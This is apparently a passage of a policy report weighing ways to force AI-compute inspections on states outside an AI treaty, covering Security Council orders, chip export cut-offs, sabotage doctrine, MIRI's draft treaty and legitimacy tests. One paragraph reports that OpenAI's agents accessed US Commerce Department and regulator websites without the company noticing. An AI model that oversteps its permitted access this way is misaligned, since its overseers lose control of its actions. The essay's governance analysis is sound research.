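A UN Security Council decision under Chapter VII can bind a state that has joined no AI agreement, as earlier decisions bound Iraq. The Council has broad discretion over what counts as a threat to the peace. In Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, it treated the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a general threat and ordered every state to keep them from terrorists. A similar resolution on AI could order states to declare large groups of chips and admit inspectors. Resolution 1540 did not create an inspectorate, though, and some governments objected to the Council making law for the whole world.

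The veto would protect most of the world's computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Both countries have a veto. The shares are rough because Epoch AI's list covered only a minority of the world's total.

The veto matters less if Washington and Beijing lead the agreement. Both would vote to inspect a state outside it, and they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. The target would have to have no protector among the five permanent members. Iraq had none in 1991, but Iran had one in 2026.

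The Council could also press the state to join, as American threats and Russian diplomacy pressed Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the state then turned inspectors away, it would break both the agreement and the Council's order. But, as with Syria, any penalty would normally need a further vote.

### Sanctions and export cut-offs

A coalition can act without the Council, because no state has a general right to buy another's chips. Very few companies make the essential parts. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls on equipment in 2023.

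Coalitions can also take over some monitoring from the UN. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on breaches of the sanctions against North Korea. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team that October. It works from outside North Korea and depends on information that governments share.

A cut-off does nothing about the chips a state already has. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. Scher and colleagues put that run at 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times their proposed limit. At the same pace, those chips would reach the limit in:

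57 days / 3 = 19 days

If a tenth of the chips failed every year and nobody could replace them, about 1,200 would remain after five years, and they would still reach the limit in 32 days. A cut-off would therefore need to start before a state had bought a few thousand chips. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, the original 2,048 chips would need more than five years to reach it, and a cut-off would have time to work.

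A cut-off gets inspectors into a site only if the excluded state decides that admitting them is worth it, and Iraq's experience suggests that this depends on a believable promise of relief. A coalition would do better to say in advance exactly which visits would end the restrictions, and no member should be able to add conditions afterwards. The draft's restrictions are also very broad, covering AI chips and, unless the members authorize a sale, every chip at least as advanced as the 28-nanometre generation, which dates from around 2011 and includes many chips in ordinary electronics.

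### Sabotage and attack

Some writers expect governments to stop a dangerous AI project by damaging it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that if one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that expecting this would deter every state from trying.

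"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of steps in which a rival would start with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with a training run. Open cyberattacks on the data center or its power supply would follow, and then physical attacks. The paper argues that states are already in roughly this situation, because large data centers are easy to damage. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that governments make the steps clear to each other, build data centers away from cities, and allow some inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless project by mistake.

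That last idea gives a state outside the agreement a reason to admit inspectors, since a visit could remove the grounds for an attack. But it works only if the state believes a clean report would protect it, and Iran was attacked while the IAEA was still inspecting it.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. A training run is harder to identify than a missile launch because it looks much like other heavy computing, and nobody agrees on how close to success a project must be before rivals strike. Sabotage may also only delay the work, since destroying the chips does not destroy the model if its owner has copied the weights elsewhere. Rivals have time to notice a project that needs a huge data center and many months of training, but a run like DeepSeek's might be over before they had agreed on what they were seeing.

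The nuclear record offers limited support for sabotage and less for bombing. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, had destroyed many Iranian centrifuges by 2010, but Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq then put far more people and money into a secret program. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and force it to negotiate away its program have not succeeded so far.

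Attacks also tend to end whatever access inspectors had, as Operation Desert Fox did in Iraq and the 2025 strikes did at Iran's damaged sites. An attacker that wants inspectors inside afterwards still has to offer the state something.

The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's authority or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also claim a right to use force against an imminent attack. Training a model is hard to describe as an imminent attack, since the danger may come from losing control of the model, without anyone intending to attack.

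### MIRI's terms for members and outsiders

The MIRI draft contains an inspection procedure for members and a threat against non-members. Any member could request a challenge inspection, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. They would have other ways of checking each other, including continuous monitoring of declared sites and their own intelligence. In practice, challenge inspections would target third countries.

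Once the Council approved an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to let the team in, compared with up to 108 hours at an undeclared site under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During the wait, officials from a member state could search vehicles leaving the site and also people, whom the convention does not allow inspectors to search. The inspected member would have to approve the inspectors, and no member could face more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

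Another version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shares power more widely. It comes from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The council in this version would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and a majority could approve an inspection. If all fifteen voted, eight votes would be enough to inspect an American or Chinese site over its government's objection. Smaller states would find this fairer, but Washington and Beijing would find such a treaty much harder to sign. Scher and colleagues say the two-member council reflects where the power lies.

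The 24-hour rule is worded to cover any "nation" with a suspected site, but a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. Under the draft, a non-member would in practice face a request for information, followed by pressure. Members promise to help, or at least not hinder, one another's reasonable measures against dangerous AI development in non-member states. The draft encourages but does not require members to share intelligence on such development, and it obliges them to offer asylum to informants.

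If pressure fails, Article XII lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a member or non-member when there is credible evidence that the target is building superintelligence or is about to try. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They are a last resort and, except in emergencies, should come after steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or use the attack to change a government. Other members could not retaliate. The Executive Council would review each action afterwards.

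These limits are better than none, but two features weaken them. First, the draft presumes that any unauthorized training above its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Members could therefore consider a small state that repeated DeepSeek's two-month run a lawful target, whatever its intentions. Second, each member judges the evidence for itself before it acts, much as the United States and Britain did in 2003. If the United States or China attacked, it could also block the Executive Council from finding against it.

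Members can promise not to treat such an attack on one another as aggression, but they cannot waive an outsider's rights under the Charter, which overrides conflicting treaties. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51, the right of self-defence, and list Desert Fox among their precedents. They defend writing the threat down by arguing that deterrence works better when everyone knows the terms. That is a reasonable point about deterrence, but it does not make the strikes legal.

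They also acknowledge that no government is ready to sign, and propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows.

### Milder plans

Other American and Chinese experts have focused on what the two governments might accept sooner. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported on proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. The proposals appear to have been first published in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson and Jiang both took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

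Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes that AI never decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that the two countries agree on what "meaningful human control" means. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents. The reported proposals include no limits on training and no inspections, so "nuclear-style" in the headline refers to red lines and hotlines rather than IAEA-style inspections. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

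The Center for American Progress, another American think tank, also proposed something the leaders could do quickly. It suggested that Presidents Trump and Xi issue a joint statement after their September talks, as a first step towards gaining time for AI control to catch up with AI development.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) comes closest to inspections. The paper, by American, Chinese and other researchers, discusses three ways of checking shared safety commitments, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure. The researchers present these as options that need more research and testing, and want the United States and China to develop verification tools that both can trust.

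None of these plans would give anyone a right to enter a data center in a third country, but they could make the harsher routes less dangerous. If the United States sabotaged a data center in a third country where Chinese companies rented chips, Beijing would need to learn quickly whether it was the target. It could find out through a hotline like Jiang's, provided officials answered the call. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023.

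## The cost in sovereignty and legitimacy

When inspectors get into a foreign data center, the host loses some control over its own affairs, and the inspecting body may lose the trust it needs for its next visit. Whether an inspection is worth these losses depends partly on the body's legitimacy, meaning whether it has any right to inspect.

### How to judge an inspecting body

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines legitimacy as the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. On this account, people have a reason to respect a legitimate institution's rules even when they dislike a particular one. The paper distinguishes having this right from being widely believed to have it. An inspectorate that hid its spying well enough could be widely seen as legitimate when it wasn't.

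Legitimacy also differs from legality. A Security Council order legally binds a state, but that does not show that the five permanent members deserve their vetoes. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later paper by Buchanan and Keohane, makes a similar point about NATO's 1999 bombing over Kosovo, treating its legality and its legitimacy as separate questions.

An inspection can also be effective without being legitimate. An inspector who bribes a technician for a copy of a site's logs may learn everything about the site, but has no right to the logs. Effectiveness still affects legitimacy, because an institution that cannot do its job has little claim to impose rules on anyone.

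Buchanan and Keohane's standard comes down to five tests:

- Consent: democratic states should agree to the institution and go on agreeing. Buchanan and Keohane reject the idea that every state must consent, because that would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They also doubt that a weak state's consent proves much when it cannot afford to stay out, as with the World Trade Organization.
- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security, liberty and subsistence.
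- Comparative benefit: it must provide something that states could not get without it, and no realistic alternative should do the job much better.
- Integrity: its conduct must roughly match its stated goals and procedures. The UN's oil-for-food program in Iraq did badly here, because UN bodies did not follow their own oversight rules while Iraq collected kickbacks.
- Accountability: somebody must have standards to hold it to, enough information to apply them, and the power to impose a cost. It has to be the right somebody. The World Bank has long been accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors. People outside the institution must also be able to challenge who holds it to account.

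The more of these tests an institution passes, and the more fully it passes them, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Buchanan and Keohane allow that it could fail one or two and still be legitimate if the alternatives were bad enough and it was willing to correct itself. Because outsiders rarely know enough to apply the tests directly, they suggest that people presume an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds the information they need to judge it, just as a buyer would distrust a used car that the seller won't let a mechanic examine.

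Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, China's consent would do little to establish a right to inspect, because China is not a democracy. But an AI agreement without China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers, and would probably fail the test of comparative benefit.

### What an outsider loses

A state that has to admit inspectors loses control over part of its territory. The version of MIRI's draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would let foreign officials search people leaving a suspected site. If a state outside the treaty accepted those terms, officials its voters could not remove might search cleaners and other workers on their way home.

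The state also gives up secrets, some of which belong to hospitals, banks or foreign customers who rent the machines. Small countries lose more, because a state with a single large site reveals nearly all of its computing when it opens that site, while a great power with hundreds of data centers reveals only a small part.

An outsider would also face rules that it did not help to write. In the draft, only members vote at the yearly conference, with one vote each. In an emergency, the head of the inspecting agency could tighten the limits on computing immediately, and the change would stand for thirty days without a vote, so a site that had been within the limits could suddenly exceed them. Any member could file a complaint that another member had misused sabotage or air strikes, but a state that suffered the strikes could not complain unless it had joined.

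Defenders can fairly answer that a government outside the agreement could join and vote. But it would have to accept limits on training, bans on some research and constant monitoring as a package, even if it objected to only one of them.

A host's dependence on the inspectors' home states is harder to see in a treaty text. The chips, the instruments and most of the people who understand them would come from a few countries. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official, described in July 2026 how the US government had suspended access to Anthropic's most capable model under export controls, then released the model two weeks later to roughly a hundred American institutions. Europeans who relied on it had no say. Similarly, a host might fall out of compliance because Washington held up a spare part for a power meter.

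Admitting inspectors can also raise the risk of attack, and not only by revealing site plans. If inspectors find a burst of power use that nobody can explain, the state's rivals can cite an official finding to justify a strike, whereas they would have had only a suspicion if the state had refused entry.

### What the inspecting body loses

A body that inspects unwilling hosts usually needs a powerful government behind it, and then struggles to look independent of that government. American eavesdropping through UNSCOM damaged the whole organization, although most of its staff had no part in it.

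Compulsion also works best on states without powerful allies, so enforcement becomes selective. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by Randall Stone showing that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund was more lenient with borrowers that had rich and powerful patrons. An AI inspectorate would face the same pressure whenever a suspected site was in a country closely allied with the United States or China. After it yielded a few times, governments would see a decision to inspect as a sign that the target lacked protectors, rather than as evidence about its data center.

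An inspecting body that other states distrust may also attract fewer members. In their later paper, Buchanan and Keohane consider a coalition of democracies that intervenes abroad without the Security Council. They warn that states that regard the coalition as illegitimate might close their airspace to it, press their allies to do the same, and form new alliances against it. Cooperation on trade and climate could suffer too. Such an alliance would be a particular danger to an AI agreement, because outsiders who pooled their chips could train larger models than any of them could alone.

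Compulsion might also bring in members, because joining becomes the better option if outsiders face inspections anyway and cannot buy chips. But Buchanan and Keohane argue that support based on self-interest or fear is less stable, since interests change and threats fade. North Korea, for example, stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty only while that suited it.

### The argument for overriding a refusal

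The best case for inspecting a state that refuses has four premises:

1. AI developed in one state could gravely harm people everywhere.
2. Inspecting that state's data centers would substantially reduce the danger.
3. Milder means have failed, or would fail in the time available.
4. The inspecting body will use its power only for this purpose.

If all four premises are true, the state's refusal protects its sovereignty by putting everyone else at risk, and other states may override it. But people dispute each premise.

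They disagree most about the danger itself. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and that superintelligence is "an ambiguous and unproven concept". More recent events count somewhat against this view. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial regulator without the company noticing. This shows that developers can lose track of their systems, though it is far from a threat to everyone.

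Public opinion does not settle whether such inspections would be legitimate either. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, a forum post by josefely (2026), cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Some of them were probably thinking of jobs or electricity bills, and American voters cannot authorize inspections in other countries, such as Brazil.

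A defender of the premise can reply that a small chance of an enormous harm is enough. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a site is running a dangerous project, and that threatening its government would stop the project half the time. The threat also has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 100,000 people, which makes 1,000 expected deaths. If a dangerous project has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, the threat saves, on average:

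0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 80 million lives

An official who puts the project's chance of killing everyone at one in 10,000 would still calculate that the threat saves 80,000 lives in expectation. The calculation favors making the threat until that chance falls below about one in 800,000. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a flaw in the reply, which would let any government that could imagine a large enough disaster justify a threat on almost any suspicion. The premise therefore needs specific evidence about the site, and someone other than the threatening government has to judge that evidence.

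*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), a reply to Buchanan and Keohane's work on preventive war, raises the related problem of how a state can be liable for harm that others only expect it to cause. The problem is a strong objection to bombing a data center but a weaker one to inspecting it. Similarly, a court can let the police search a house before anyone has proved that its owner did something wrong. But when an inspection depends on a threat of bombing, the objection applies to the threat.

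The second premise, that inspection would reduce the danger, depends on how much computing a dangerous project needs. Without instruments installed beforehand, inspectors could not tell what a site's chips had computed the month before. AI Frontiers adds that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, a scarce material that governments can withhold. Smugglers move chips, better algorithms need fewer of them, and finished models are easy to copy.

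But inspectors can prevent future harm without reconstructing the past. They can watch the host switch chips off, or install the missing meters. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and audit. That premise is sound for projects that occupy a large site for months, but weak for anything a state could train on a few hundred chips. A treaty without inspections also has a poor precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons program under it until defectors exposed the program (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

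Those who say that milder means would fail usually argue that sanctions take years, while a training run may take weeks. But a run that finishes in three weeks would also be over before a government that needs two months of threats could get inspectors in. The third premise is therefore most plausible for a project that is too fast for sanctions but slow enough to inspect, perhaps one lasting from several months to two years. Even then, the other side should have offered something first. AI Frontiers would rely on standards bodies, such as those that govern civil aviation and telecommunications. These are much less intrusive, but they would do little about a government determined to train in secret.

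The fourth premise, about trust, is the hardest to satisfy for an outsider who remembers UNSCOM. Expertise is scarce and politically concentrated. Il Foglio's *Trump and the agreement on a ‘spontaneous’ AI border order* (2026) complains that several employees of AI evaluation organizations come from the companies they are supposed to check. Inspectors would often have the same background, so a host could suspect them of working for a competitor as easily as for a spy agency.

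Defenders can reply that the body need not earn trust in advance if outsiders can check its conduct. It could publish how many inspections it carried out and where, who voted for each one, and how often it turned down a request, without revealing anything about the sites. It would still have to keep planned inspections secret, since even a week's notice would make a surprise visit useless. But it could publish its reasons afterwards, and if it refused, governments would have grounds to withdraw their support.

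### A project that inspects others and is not inspected

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe an International Monopoly, in which the leading governments stop competing and build advanced AI together in one project, while inspectors make sure that nobody else builds a rival. They note that many scholars and policymakers wanted such a monopoly for nuclear technology in the early atomic age. They think an AI monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might erode national sovereignty.

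Monitoring is probably easier if only the joint project may do large-scale training. Inspectors elsewhere then only have to establish that nobody else is training at that scale, without having to work out which kind of training a large cluster is doing. Defenders of the project could add that inspecting it would be dangerous, because each visitor might carry away methods that the monopoly exists to contain.

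That defense is hard to reconcile with the first premise of the argument above. If AI developed in one place could gravely harm everyone, so could AI developed by the joint project. Anyone who uses the premise to justify inspecting outsiders must also accept it as a reason to inspect the project, which would have the most powerful systems in the world and no competitor to restrain it. The exemption would also fail the test of accountability, because the people most exposed to the project's mistakes could not see them or penalize the project for them.

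Its defenders might cite Buchanan and Keohane's allowance for grim alternatives. If the realistic alternative were an unrestrained race, an institution that failed on accountability could still be worth supporting for a while. But the allowance assumes that the institution will correct itself, and a project that grew stronger than every outside government would have less and less reason to. The Soviet Union raised a similar concern about the 1946 US plan for international control of atomic energy, which it rejected. Under that plan, the United States would have kept its own bombs until the system was working.

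A project with many owners would be somewhat better than one state's project, because the owners could watch each other. Outsiders would still depend on the owners' goodwill unless they could appoint their own inspectors. These inspectors could check the project's safety tests, security and how its models are used without copying its training methods.

The United States would have a milder version of this problem if it led inspections abroad today. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a White House accord on safety controls. A former government official argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that it does not legally compel the companies to change their behavior. Görgen adds that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and designates no public authority to receive reports.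 If the United States demanded inspections elsewhere, it would be asking foreign laboratories to accept more than the accord requires of American ones.

### One data center and three routes

A hypothetical democracy of 30 million people has stayed out of an AI agreement led by the United States and China. It has one large site with 20,000 H100s, which it says it uses only to run finished models. Satellite pictures show new cooling equipment there, and the agreement's members want to inspect the site.

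The table scores three ways of getting inspectors in, from 0 (fails the test) to 2 (passes it). It assumes that the state still wants to buy more chips and that no permanent member vetoes the Council's order. The scores are judgments, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them.

| Test | Purchase conditions | Security Council order | Coalition threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 1 | 1 | 0 |
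| Minimal moral acceptability | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Comparative benefit | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accountability | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Under purchase conditions, the host state agrees to visits so that it can buy its next chips. It can refuse, so there is some consent, but its choice is not entirely free because there are so few suppliers. Refusing to sell chips normally violates nobody's basic rights, so the score for rights is 2. The benefit is limited because a new license does not automatically cover chips the state already owns. Integrity gets a 1 because the exporting government also wants its own companies to win and could use the conditions to hold back a competitor. Accountability gets a 0 because export officials answer to their own government and the host state has nowhere to take a complaint.

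The Council's scores are based partly on a later paper by Buchanan and Keohane, in which they gave it low marks for transparency, found no provision for judges to review its decisions, and called its record on integrity mixed, but still judged it legitimate. The state accepted the Council's authority when it joined the UN, though it had no vote on this order. The order hurts nobody, but sanctions to enforce it could hurt ordinary people, as sanctions did in Iraq. The Council scores best on benefit because its inspectors could enter any site in the country and report to fifteen governments.

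The coalition threatens sabotage, and then air strikes, unless inspectors get in within a month. The state has agreed to none of this, and carrying out the threat could kill technicians who have done nothing wrong. The threat has the advantage that no veto can block it, but bombing would end access to the site. The coalition scores 1 for integrity because the draft treaty sets written limits on attacks and provides for later review. It scores 0 for accountability because the target has no right to complain.

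Frequent use of force without Council authorization did not make the practice acceptable, though it is commonly cited as a defense. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) cites one count of at least 200 uses of force before the end of the Cold War that had neither explicit Council authorization nor a plausible claim of self-defense. The article also stresses that there was still wide agreement against preventive force unless an attack was truly imminent.

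Buchanan and Keohane offer a better defense, arguing that the Council's legitimacy is not exclusive. If the Council repeatedly fails at one of its main tasks, blocks others from doing it and is unlikely to improve, people may try to build a better institution, provided the attempt is likely to succeed and unlikely to make things worse. This argument supports a standing body with rules and outside review, but gives little support to a few governments issuing an ultimatum.

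The scores depend on the example. If the state already had all the chips it wanted, purchase conditions would offer it almost no benefit, and their score would drop to 4. If a permanent member protected the state, there would be no Council order to score. If the state were a dictatorship, its refusal would matter less on Buchanan and Keohane's account, and a coalition of mostly democratic states might earn a 1 for consent. The coalition's total would still be only 3, because the technicians would be in the same danger. The totals also weight all five tests equally, which favors the coalition, since a 0 for endangering lives should count for more than a 0 for paperwork.

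### Remedies

Reciprocal inspection is the most direct answer to the complaint that the strong inspect the weak. Under the START treaties, the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, and Wasil and colleagues note that the two countries resolved disputes over START I through diplomacy and a joint commission. But reciprocity also lets either side halt inspections. Russia did so in August 2022, and the United States later revoked Russian inspectors' visas. A small state could not credibly threaten to do the same, so it would need a guaranteed right. For example, whenever the agency inspected an outsider, the outsider could send two experts to the next inspection of an American or Chinese site. Washington and Beijing would strongly resist this, and their response would show how far they accepted their own rules.

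Mixed teams make it harder for one government to run an inspection for its own purposes. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, the inspected member and the member that asked for the inspection would both have to approve the inspectors. A non-member should have the same say, but with a limit on how many inspectors it can reject, so that it could not use objections to delay the visit. Supporters of mixed teams tend to overlook that a team from ten countries gives ten governments a chance to question somebody who has been inside.

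Hans Blix's rule for UNMOVIC was that governments could give intelligence but get no inspection results in return. This rule would be harder to keep in an AI agency, because the draft would have inspectors report relevant findings to an executive council made up of governments. A stricter version would tell the council only whether a site passed or failed, and release more detail only after a fail. It would also require two independent sources before an inspection, so that one country's intelligence service could not choose the target alone.

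Judicial review would help most with accountability. A small panel of judges could examine the secret evidence and decide within two days whether it justified a visit, much as a judge does before issuing a search warrant. The outsider would need the right to appear before the panel and to claim compensation if the accusation proved reckless. Buchanan and Keohane would also have governments promise, before intervening, to let an independent body study afterward what the intervention did and whether their original claims were credible. If such a body had existed in 2003, the United States and Britain would have had to defend their claims about Iraq's weapons before it. The main weakness of this remedy is that neither would have been likely to agree to it beforehand.

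Sharing benefits gives the host something in return for its lost privacy. The IAEA and the OPCW support peaceful uses of the technologies they police. For AI, the benefit could be safety information. Accascina notes that Britain and the United States already test leading models by agreement with the companies, which gives them assurance that the other 191 UN members lack. He suggests a small UN testing unit. An inspected state could receive the unit's results and help choose the tests. Benefits are less useful when the state badly needs them, because the offer then starts to look like the pressure it was meant to replace.

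An expiry date would require supporters of inspections to win votes to continue them. The sanctions on Iraq stayed in force until the Council voted to lift them, so a single permanent member could keep them in place. If an inspection order lapsed after two years unless the Council renewed it, a single permanent member could end it. The draft treaty requires a review conference every three years, but its powers would continue whatever the conference concluded. A cheat could try to wait out an expiry date, so the order should also say that blocking a visit pauses the countdown.

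A state could also consent in advance while staying outside the agreement. Buchanan and Keohane proposed "precommitment regimes", in which a fragile democracy would authorize chosen partners to intervene if somebody overthrew its government by force. The government could revoke the authorization at will, and the Security Council could cancel the arrangement by a vote that no member could veto. An AI version could let inspectors visit a site if its power use passed an agreed level, and require 90 days' notice for withdrawal. A notice of withdrawal would give the other side reason for suspicion while its inspectors still had the right to visit.

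These remedies would improve some routes in the example more than others. The purchase conditions would reach a total of 7 if an international agency made the visits and the host could appeal to a panel, which would raise integrity to 2 and accountability to 1. The Security Council order would also reach 7 if it had an expiry date and judges could review it. The coalition could reach 4 by accepting outside review and opening its own sites on the same terms. It would still score 0 for consent and moral acceptability, because it would still be threatening to bomb people who never agreed to its rules.
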